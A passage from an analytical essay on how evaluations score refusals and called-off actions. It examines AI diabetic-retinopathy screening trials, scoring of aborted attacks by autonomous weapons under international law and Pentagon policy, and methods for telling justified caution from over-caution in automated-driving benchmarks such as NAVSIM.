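The trial of IDx-DR, the eye test that the FDA authorised in 2018, had goals of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic eye disease. Staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course, then took two pictures of each eye. If the software rejected the pictures, staff could make up to three attempts,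 then widen the patient's pupils with drops and make up to three more. Professional photographers also took a fuller set of images, which experts in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results. IDx, the maker, funded the trial, but an outside contractor kept it from accessing the software and the results until the end.

IDx-DR achieved 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity for "more than mild" disease, after correction for the extra high-risk patients the investigators had recruited. The formal statistical test was easier to pass than the goals suggest, because the data only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent.

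### Three ways to count 33 patients

Experts completed a grading for 852 of the participants. IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of them because it judged their images too poor.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detects disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR detects none | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

Abràmoff and colleagues left the patients in the bottom row out of their calculation. An evaluator could also count them as errors, or treat them like positive results on the grounds that both groups should see a specialist. The percentages below come from the raw counts, so they differ slightly from the corrected ones.

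| Treatment of the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as errors | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Counted as referrals | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

If the refusals count as errors, ten patients are enough to make IDx-DR miss its 85 per cent goal for sensitivity. It would still pass the formal test, because the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval stays above 77 per cent.

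Counting refusals as errors gives a useful worst case, but no clinic would produce it, because staff would have to send home all ten patients with the disease and refer all 23 without it. Counting refusals as referrals is closer to how clinics should use the device. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, staff should retest or refer a patient who gets no result.

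Counting refusals as referrals also discourages unnecessary refusals. If IDx-DR had declined 25 more of the patients it correctly cleared, its specificity with refusals excluded would have barely changed, falling from 89.5 to 89.1 per cent. With refusals counted as referrals, it would have fallen from 86.3 to just under 82.5 per cent, and the device would have missed its goal. Excluding refusals therefore has the same flaw as leaving stops out of the driving test, where Vehicle C passed despite making 48 unnecessary stops.

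The FDA accepted the exclusion but also looked at coverage, which was 96.1 per cent. The maker's test plan required newly trained staff to get usable pictures from at least 80 per cent of patients. That minimum was lenient because it would have let the device decline up to one patient in five.

Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case for the 40 patients without a completed expert grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 per cent, but they noted that the device would still have passed the formal test. They gave no worst case for the 33 patients whom the device declined to judge.

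### What the guidance requires

In its 2007 guidance, the FDA had advised makers not to discard equivocal results, because doing so would probably bias the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It suggested calculating both measures twice, first counting these results as positive and then as negative. For IDx-DR, the first calculation gives 88.0 per cent sensitivity and 86.3 per cent specificity, and the second gives 83.2 and 89.9. Publishing both pairs would show how much the device's safety depends on clinics following up the patients it declines to judge. But the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA added that this approach might not suit every device.

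Researchers who publish diagnostic studies often follow a reporting standard called STARD. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* explains that they should state how they handled unclear results, and encourages them to report how many there were and why. Researchers may ignore unclear results, put them in a separate category, or count them all as right or all as wrong. In a study of scans for appendicitis in children, for example, the researchers counted every unclear scan as wrong, either as a miss if the child had appendicitis or as a false alarm if not.

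STARD therefore makes the choice visible but leaves it to researchers, who still choose differently. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), researchers in Liberia excluded unreadable images from their accuracy figures. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) gives results both ways. The software found 14 of 19 patients with the disease (a sensitivity of 74 per cent) when the researchers used every image, and 12 of 15 (80 per cent) when they left out the poor ones. Neither figure is precise, because so few patients had the disease.

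### The 2026 clearance of iPredict-DR

On 2 July 2026 the FDA cleared iPredict-DR, an eye test, after its maker showed that it was substantially equivalent to IDx-DR. The FDA's published summary (2026) gives a sensitivity of 85.6 per cent (184 of 215) and a specificity of 91.8 per cent (602 of 656). The software obtained usable images from 99.1 per cent of patients (863 of 871).

The analysts treated a patient as having the disease if the experts could not grade the images. Clearing such a patient counted as a miss, and reporting disease counted as correct. This rule gives the device credit for caution where even experts can't tell, and a careful doctor would probably refer the patient too. But it also means the sensitivity figure doesn't purely measure how well the software finds the disease.

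The summary doesn't show which cells of the results table include the eight patients without a usable image. The four cells add up to 871, so all eight must be in the table. If two of them were ill patients whom the analysts scored as correct referrals, scoring them as errors would reduce sensitivity to 84.7 per cent. That is below the goal for IDx-DR, although the summary gives no such goal for iPredict-DR.

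Companies now compete on how rarely their devices decline to give a result. AEYE Health announced that its eye test gave a result for more than 99 per cent of patients in two trials, using a single picture of each eye (Healio, 2024). According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the maker of IDx-DR tested a new version of its software using the share of patients with a result as a main measure, alongside sensitivity and specificity. The new version gave a result for 95.2 per cent of patients, slightly below the old version's 96.4 per cent.

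A device can also decline too rarely. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports a test of software that accepted 99.5 per cent of the eyes at a public health centre in India. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, but the software accepted 46 of them. Cataracts clouded 21 of the 50. A refusal might have sent some of those patients to a doctor who could treat the cataract, but a table of coverage rates would count that refusal against the device.

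### Refusals in Thai, Indian and German clinics

A refusal has little effect on a patient in a trial, because a specialist will grade the patient's eyes anyway. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect outside that setting. Google researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used the company's eye-screening software. The nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting weeks for an answer, which the software could give in minutes.

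The nurses worked quickly, often in rooms that were too bright for good pictures, and the software rejected about a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses found this especially frustrating when a rejected picture looked healthy to them. The study describes how refusals burden patients and staff, but it can't establish how many missed diagnoses the refusals prevented.

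A larger Thai study followed between December 2018 and March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 31.5 per cent of 7,651 patients needed a referral. That figure combines all the reasons for referral, including disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so readers can't tell from it how many patients had to travel because the software declined to judge their images.

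*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a sample of 4,537 patients after Google's software had screened about 600,000. The software found 20.9 per cent of the photographs unreadable, while a panel of doctors found 13.1 per cent unreadable. Clinics referred patients whose photographs the software could not read. If the sample is representative, the software gave unreadable results to roughly 46,000 more patients than the doctors would have, though some of them would have needed a referral anyway.

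This is ability-limited caution, since a doctor could have read many of the same photographs. The developers also chose how strict to make the image check. Brant and colleagues explain that they set it to favour the accuracy of the later diagnosis, and that each clinic could in principle adjust it. Their accuracy figures cover only readable photographs, so a stricter check could improve the published accuracy while requiring more people to make a second trip.

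*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of IDx-DR on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. The test used no eye drops and allowed no retakes after the software rejected a set of images. The software gave a result for 63.4 per cent of patients and rejected the images of 26.1 per cent. Staff couldn't obtain any images from the remaining 10.5 per cent.

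The American trial reached a far higher figure, 96.1 per cent, but much of that came from retakes and eye drops. Only 64.7 per cent of participants had succeeded at the first attempt. The operator's skill matters too. In Germany, a medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9 per cent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8 per cent after a break of more than six months. A regulator that approves a device for its high coverage is therefore partly approving the way staff use it.

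The German data also show why leaving these patients out can mislead. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, while those whose images the software rejected were 61. Staff failed to get images from 37 per cent of patients with severe disease in the left eye, compared with 10.5 per cent of all patients. A screening programme most needs to find people like these, and an accuracy figure that excludes them does not measure whether the programme found them.

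### The errors that trauma care accepts

Emergency medicine sets separate limits for too little caution and too much. Under-triage means sending a seriously injured person somewhere other than a trauma centre, and over-triage means sending a person who didn't need a trauma centre to one. The American College of Surgeons has long advised trauma systems to keep under-triage below 5 per cent, and to accept over-triage of 25 to 35 per cent to achieve this.

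Whether IDx-DR would meet those limits depends on how one calculates the rates. An evaluator can divide missed cases by the number of patients with the disease, and false alarms by the number without it. The Cribari method, which trauma centres often use, divides missed cases by the number of negative results, and false alarms by the number of positive results. Both columns below leave out the 33 declined cases.

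| | By true condition | By decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom IDx-DR cleared | 25 of 198 ill = 12.6% | 25 of 581 cleared = 4.3% |
| Patients reported as ill without disease at that level | 65 of 621 = 10.5% | 65 of 238 reported as ill = 27.3% |

IDx-DR falls within the trauma limits when its error rates are calculated by the device's decision. When they are calculated by patients' true condition, the share of ill patients it misses is more than twice what a 5 per cent limit would allow. The figures in the right-hand column also depend on how common the disease is. In a clinic where the disease is less common than in the trial, a smaller share of the cleared patients would be ill, even if the software were no better at finding disease.

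The goals for IDx-DR would have let it miss 15 per cent of ill patients. It is understandable that this tolerance is much higher than in trauma care, because an injured person may die within hours, while diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly. In the decision summary on Innolitics, the FDA reasoned that later screening would give more chances to catch a missed case. But Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so many patients may not get another chance soon.

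The paperwork for AEYE Health's eye test, which the FDA cleared in 2022, is more open about accepting needless referrals. With two images per eye, the test's specificity fell slightly short of its preset goal. A summary on Innolitics quotes the paperwork as stating that this "does not involve any risks", because the device's high sensitivity meant it would not miss ill patients.

### Patients waiting for the same specialist

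A needless referral may well pose no risk to the patient who gets it, but it may harm other patients who need the same appointment. Trauma surgeons have seen what can happen when resources run short. Eric Frykberg, an American surgeon, compared terrorist bombings and found that a larger share of critically injured survivors died where over-triage was higher. Over-triage could have contributed to these deaths, because a surgical team treating a minor injury can't treat a severe one at the same time. But the bombings were few and differed in many ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that over-triage was the cause.

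Eye trials count the harm of longer waits only indirectly. When specificity falls, more people without the disease take up appointments, but neither sensitivity nor specificity shows how long anyone waits. In the IDx-DR trial, 238 patients got a positive result and 33 got no result. If all 271 had gone to a specialist, 88 of them would not have had the disease at the level the device was looking for. An eye clinic with room for 250 of these patients could have seen everyone with a positive result, but not all 33 patients without a result as well.

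The FDA considered only the person tested when it weighed benefits against risks. It concluded that a false positive posed no significant risk, because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. That advice is sound where there are enough specialists. When Google began its work in Thailand, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and Thailand aimed to screen 60 per cent of them each year. Each percentage-point increase in the referral rate would mean 27,000 more appointments a year, or 135 for every retinal specialist if no other doctor could take them.

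## Weapons: mission measures and the duty to call off an attack

The law of war sometimes requires armed forces to call off an attack. A test that counts every abandoned attack as a failed mission therefore treats some lawful results as defects. Armed forces still have a reason to judge weapons by the targets they hit, because the enemy may escape or fire first when a weapon calls off an attack.

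### The legal duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I*, the 1977 treaty that also requires legal review of new weapons, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They may not launch the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even after launch, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, explains that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates and must take account of changes on the ground.

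The law doesn't forbid all harm to civilians. Many states interpret "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", although Quéguiner notes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that customary law is more detailed. The full rules still apply when an aircraft attacks a target on land.

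The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply to machines. If a weapon can't tell a bus from a troop carrier, it will never become apparent to the weapon that it is about to hit a bus. Poor perception could therefore make it look as if there is seldom reason to call off an attack. The people who plan the attack have to compensate for the weapon's poor perception, for instance by using it only where there are no buses, and to do that they need to know how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

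The lawyers who review a new weapon under Article 36 need to know whether it stops an attack when it should, and much of that evidence has to come from tests. If the testers recorded only hits, the lawyers would have little of it. Article 36 prescribes no test method or pass mark, and doesn't require states to publish their reviews.

### How a test might score an attack called off

A defence ministry usually sets a threshold, or pass mark, for each important measure. Common measures are reliability, the time taken to attack and the probability of a successful engagement. The last is often the product of several other probabilities. If a weapon works 95 per cent of the time, then finds its target 90 per cent of the time and hits 90 per cent of the targets it finds, its overall probability of success is about 77 per cent. Unless the testers treat it separately, a decision to call off the attack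 lowers this figure just as a faulty fuse would.

The US Army writes failure definitions and scoring criteria for its systems, and a panel uses them to classify each incident in a test. The panel can rule an event "no test" if, for example, range equipment broke down. An attack the weapon called off could therefore count as a failure, a success or "no test".

The choice can reverse the ranking of two weapons. In an invented trial, each weapon is launched at a military vehicle 100 times. In 30 of these runs, the range staff drive an empty bus up beside the target after launch, and the commander's orders forbid an attack with a bus so close. Weapon J attacks in 60 of the 70 runs without a bus and calls off 27 of the 30 attacks with one. Weapon K attacks in 68 of the runs without a bus but calls off only six of the attacks with one. Every attack that isn't called off hits the military vehicle.

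| How the panel scores a called-off attack | Weapon J | Weapon K |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 63% | 92% |
| No test | 100% | 100% |
| Success if the bus was there, failure if not | 87% | 74% |

The last row also counts an attack beside the bus as a failure. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, only K would pass by the first method and only J by the last. Treating called-off attacks as no test entirely hides the difference between J and K, just as leaving out stops hid the difference between Vehicles B and C.

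The last method works because the staff know when the bus was there, just as engineers on a test track know that a steel plate is harmless. It also requires the staff to stage the bus. Without the 30 runs that include it, K would score 97 per cent and J 86, and calling off the attack would never have been the right decision in the test.

Outsiders can seldom find out which method testers used for a particular weapon. Governments often classify the required values or don't publish them, and the Pentagon's test office often puts detailed results only in restricted versions of its reports. Even the list of reviewed weapons can be secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through the Pentagon's special review for autonomous weapons.

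A threshold that protects civilians can be public. In 2008 the Pentagon announced that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017, when too few of its weapons met the limit. Because the limit was public, anyone could see the change.

A record of called-off attacks may also reflect the operator's caution rather than the machine's, as California's disengagement counts did. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets by itself. An operator still decides whether to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A low abort rate might mean that the drone finds the right targets or that its operators rarely question it.

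### Real targets and false ones

Operations researchers have studied a related problem with munitions that search an area and destroy themselves when they attack. David Jacques and Meir Pachter, at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, published models of such weapons in the early 2000s. In these models a false target is anything the weapon might mistake for a real one, such as a decoy, a burnt-out tank or a farm lorry.

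Suppose there is one real target at a random point in the search, along with an average of N false targets. When the weapon meets the real target, it attacks with probability T. It attacks each false target it meets with probability f. Since it can attack only once, its chance of attacking the real target is

$$T \times \frac{1-e^{-fN}}{fN}$$

The fraction is the chance that the weapon hasn't already been used up on something else. A developer who lowers the confidence required for an attack raises both T and f. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a strict weapon has T = 0.70 and f = 0.02, and a lenient one has T = 0.95 and f = 0.20.

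| | Strict weapon | Lenient weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One false target on average: attacks the real target | 69% | 86% |
| One false target on average: attacks a false target | 1% | 10% |
| Ten false targets on average: attacks the real target | 63% | 41% |
| Ten false targets on average: attacks a false target | 12% | 58% |

When there are few false targets, the lenient weapon scores better on a test that counts only attacks on real targets, even though it attacks the wrong thing far more often. The stricter weapon starts to score better at between three and four false targets. A ministry that tests on an almost empty range could therefore choose the lenient weapon and then use it near a town, where it would be worse even at hitting real targets.

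So a measure based on hits alone doesn't always reward a low threshold for attacking. But when it rewards restraint, that is because a false attack wastes the munition. The score would be the same whether the farm lorry was abandoned or had a family inside.

That incentive weakens as the search goes on. Suppose the weapon finds an object that is 10 per cent likely to be the real target. If flying on would give it a 60 per cent chance of attacking the real one, it should fly on. When it has almost run out of fuel, it has almost no chance of attacking the real target later, so a score based on hits alone favours attacking the object, even if it is only 1 per cent likely to be the target. The weapon is then in the same position as the car that had used up its ten permitted stops. Deducting 9 points for each false attack would change this. By the penalty formula given earlier, the weapon should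 then attack only if the object is at least 90 per cent likely to be the target, even with no fuel left.

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, and to make the same kind of presumption about objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. A score can discourage unlawful attacks, but the points a weapon earns elsewhere don't make such an attack lawful.

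False targets can vastly outnumber real ones in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots were defending. A system that misjudged one friendly sortie in a thousand would have made about 41 errors if every aircraft had passed within its view. A trial with a few dozen aircraft would probably not reveal an error rate that low.

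### What holding fire can cost

Commanders have good reasons not to treat every called-off attack as a success. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, in the same waters, the crew of USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A machine defending a ship could make either error.

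Holding fire can also lead to civilian deaths. If an air-defence system doesn't fire at a missile because the target might be an airliner, the missile may hit a block of flats. An evaluator who counted only wrongful attacks would give the best mark to a weapon that never fired, even though it would protect no one from missiles.

A test that gives no points for a called-off attack and deducts none for an attack on civilians gives no weight to civilian risk. Few ministries would openly endorse this, but a measure such as "targets destroyed per mission" has the same effect unless another condition limits wrongful attacks. Soldiers who need protection can usually influence a ministry's requirements, but people who live near a future target can't, so the requirements are more likely to leave out the risk to them.

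Weapons also call off some attacks because their own abilities are limited. If a weapon aborts an attack because dust has covered its camera, a ministry has good reason to count that against the weapon's reliability. Testers need the sensor record to distinguish this from an attack called off because a bus arrived at the target.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't complete an attack within those limits, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator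 input before continuing". A weapon that breaks off an attack at the edge of its permitted area has therefore done what the policy requires, much like an EU shuttle that stops at the edge of its operational design domain.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned only a time limit. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the area limit was new in 2023 and that the department had replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement.

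The directive's stopping rule only partly matches Article 57. It requires a weapon to stop when it reaches a limit, while Article 57 requires an attacker to stop when the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. If a weapon encountered an object that might be civilian while still within its area and time limits, the rule would apply only if the commander had also set a limit on doubt, such as a minimum confidence in the identification. Other provisions help fill the gap. Senior officials must verify before development that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", and everyone who uses the weapon must follow the law of war.

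Just Security gives an example where even the limits are unclear. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that it spotted from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the area. If they may not, they should attack nothing or ask an operator, but a count of tanks destroyed would record that as a total failure.

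The directive's glossary comes closest to a scoring rule. It defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed, so a weapon that stops at a limit as designed has not failed. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not "never engaging targets". This is a sensible way to address the problem of a weapon that never fires. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of unintended attacks and no rule for weighing them against missed targets. It assigns one senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the director of the Pentagon's independent test office to oversee standards for realistic testing.

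The bar for attack is also easy to change after approval if it is a setting in the software. The directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, but they could also reprogram it to attack on weaker evidence. Engineers must test that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features, but the weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs substantially from the approved one. A small reduction in the bar might not count as a substantial difference, even if it greatly increased attacks on false targets.

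Some weapons don't need that senior review, including those that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment such as missiles, not people. These weapons are exempt because delay is especially dangerous in such attacks, but the aircraft that the Patriots shot down show that defensive weapons can also misidentify targets.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

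In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the independent test office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon. The armed services can still run their own tests, but because they want the weapons, an independent office is better placed to insist on difficult test scenarios such as the arriving bus. With half the staff, the office will probably have less time to do so.

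The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 wording remains the best public guide. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review "at appropriate classification levels", so the public may never see some of them.

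Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later that weakening the reviews would risk harm to civilians and attacks on friendly forces (Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). However, the directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it doesn't define. It does not require an operator to approve each attack.

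Congress has focused on learning about exceptions and accidents. According to AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive's review. A Senate bill would also require it to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of safety testing, according to NOTUS. Incident reports could reveal weapons that attack too readily. They would be much less likely to show that a developer had made a weapon call off fewer attacks in order to pass a test. The testing details could show this if they included how the tests scored called-off attacks.

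### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

British and NATO guidance is more general. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. NATO's principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither standard, as summarised, specifies how to score an attack that the weapon itself called off.

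Governments have discussed possible international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The *Rolling text* (2025) drafted by their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, commented on a later draft from July. That draft would prohibit autonomous weapons whose users can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires, and would require autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable.

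Those requirements would help only if defined with care. A weapon that attacks every lorry it detects, for example, is entirely predictable. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so whoever writes the requirements decides whether calling off an attack is part of what the weapon is required to do.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that support for negotiating on the basis of the group's draft had grown from over 40 states to over 70 during one session in March. But the parent treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations at November's review conference. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots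 agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. In the meantime, each defence ministry can decide for itself whether a weapon that calls off an attack to spare a bus has passed or failed its test.

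## How an evaluator can tell justified caution from incompetence

A vehicle's log shows when it stopped and for how long. Even if the log also identifies the object the software detected, as California's hard-braking reports do, it doesn't show whether a competent driver would have stopped.

An evaluator has to judge a car's decision by what the car could have known at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether caution was justified. Suppose one in 50 people who stand half hidden beside a van steps into the road. An evaluator who judges by outcome would mark 49 of every 50 stops as errors, and a developer who corrected those errors would end up with a car that doesn't stop for the one person who steps out.

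### Comparing the car with a reference driver

The most direct approach is to ask what a competent driver would have done in the same scene. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021 for automated lane keeping, includes two computer models of such a driver. In the first, the simulated driver notices a car cutting in once it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes hard only if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the second, the driver brakes in proportion to the risk, so braking can start gently and much earlier.

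In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes, recorded by instrumented cars on American roads, in which another car cut in sharply. They removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. The first model generally braked later than the humans and crashed three times. The second braked substantially earlier than the humans, and the researchers thought it might be "overly careful". A car that slows early when a neighbouring car drifts towards its lane could therefore seem timid compared with the first model but normal compared with the second.

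The humans set a high standard, since all of them had avoided a crash and the sample excluded distracted drivers. Even so, three crashes are a poor result for a model meant to represent a competent and careful driver. The two models also cover only three kinds of conflict with other vehicles, so they can't be used to judge a stop for a pedestrian.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Waymo makes the comparison stricter or more lenient by changing the model's response time, which is similar to choosing a percentile of human drivers. But the comparison measures how well a car responds once a conflict has begun, and much justified caution comes earlier. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the results of such comparisons also depend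 on how the evaluator reduces a real scene to a few numbers.

An evaluator can judge caution without a human model by calculating whether a safe way through existed. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) test autopilots only in situations that have a safe way through, and classify over-caution as a minor defect that preserves safety but may cause congestion. But their method assumes that everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so slowing for a child who might run out would count as over-caution.

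Competent drivers also differ. Some would stop for the half-hidden figure, while others would slow down and keep a foot over the brake. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that BERTHA, an EU research project, has developed driver models that represent this diversity. An evaluator could compare the vehicle with a range of reference drivers and call a stop unwarranted only if hardly any of them would have stopped.

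### Why NAVSIM's human filter does not excuse caution

In the original scenes of NAVSIM, the benchmark based on recorded drives, an evaluator can compare the system with the human driver. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a filter that drops the penalty for breaking a rule when the human broke the same one. The filter is meant to allow for errors in the data and for sensible violations, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. They also warned that it could hide real failures, because human driving isn't always safe.

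The filter usually doesn't protect a planner that slows down where the human did. Driving slowly breaks no rule but lowers the progress term, and *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that the filter works only when the human scores zero on the same measure. A human who slows for a pedestrian usually still covers some ground. Suppose the human covers 60 per cent of the distance that NAVSIM considers possible. A planner that copies the human exactly gets 0.6 for progress. Because progress carries 5/16 of the weight, the planner scores 87.5 out of 100 even if it is perfect in every other respect.

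The human drivers lose points in the same way. In the results collected in *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026), humans average 87.4 for progress under the version of NAVSIM that has the filter. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that uses the same filter to label possible paths for training planners. The filter applied in 12.2 per cent of 103,288 scenes, mostly because the human had strayed from the lane. It can't apply to progress there, because the program compares the human's progress with itself and always gives the human full marks.

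*MORE* (2026) explains that NAVSIM estimates the possible distance with a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that this planner predicts that all other road users will keep their current velocity. It therefore does not slow down for the possibility that someone standing still will step out.

Training can strengthen the bias. Xing and colleagues' planner learns partly from its own paths that earned a perfect score, which requires maximum progress. On the first version of NAVSIM, it averaged 92.9 for progress, compared with 87.5 for the human drivers. In two of the illustrated scenes, the planner overtakes the car in front while the human stays behind it. The overtaking may have been safe, but staying behind lowered the human's score.

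The filter can also pass too many paths, because it doesn't account for the reason for a violation. In the median scene where the human had strayed from the lane, 14,391 of the 16,384 possible paths failed the lane check, and the filter then passed them all. The human may have been avoiding a parked van, but the filter also passed paths that drifted the other way for no reason.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*. In one software installation, a numerical fault sent the human's simulated car kilometres off the road, so the filter cancelled nearly every penalty for leaving the road or lane. A "blind" planner, which received no information about other road users, scored 79.6, ahead of the human's 74.0. When the researchers bypassed the fault, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. They recommend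 including a blind planner in every such evaluation. This check is easy to run, and if the blind planner outscores planners that receive this information, the score is not evidence of care towards other people.

### Replaying the scene without the stop

An evaluator can also simulate what would have happened if the car had kept going. Waymo does something similar when a test driver takes over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company predicts other road users' responses, using models of human collision avoidance that it fitted to real collisions and near-collisions. For example, if the car slows for a pedestrian, the model estimates how the driver behind will react.

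To judge a stop, the evaluator has to run the scene many times and vary what the pedestrian might have done. A single replay with the pedestrian's actual movements would only judge the stop by its outcome again. If the pedestrian steps out in a share s of the runs, and the car hits them in a share h of those, the average number of collisions that the stop prevents is

$$s \times h$$

If h is one half, the stop prevents one collision per 100 encounters when s is 2 per cent, and one per 1,000 when s is 0.2 per cent. A simulator can estimate h fairly well from speeds and distances, but s has to come from data on how often real people in that position step out. The evaluator should also subtract any collisions the stop itself would cause, such as rear-end collisions.

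Replays are also less reliable because people react to cars. A pedestrian may have crossed because the car had stopped. If the simulator moves the pedestrian along the recorded path, as NAVSIM does, a car that keeps going will hit someone who would have waited in reality, and the stop will seem more valuable than it was. Modelling reactions introduces its own errors. Distelzweig and colleagues tested PDM-Closed in the same 1,000 difficult scenes with different models of the surrounding traffic, and it scored about 30 out of 100 with one model and 8 with another.

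*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts its simulations only shortly before a failure, because restarting earlier could completely change what follows. This method is better suited to evaluating emergency braking than gentle precaution. If a car slows well ahead of a possible conflict, the replay has to start early, when it is least reliable.

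### Changing one feature of the scene

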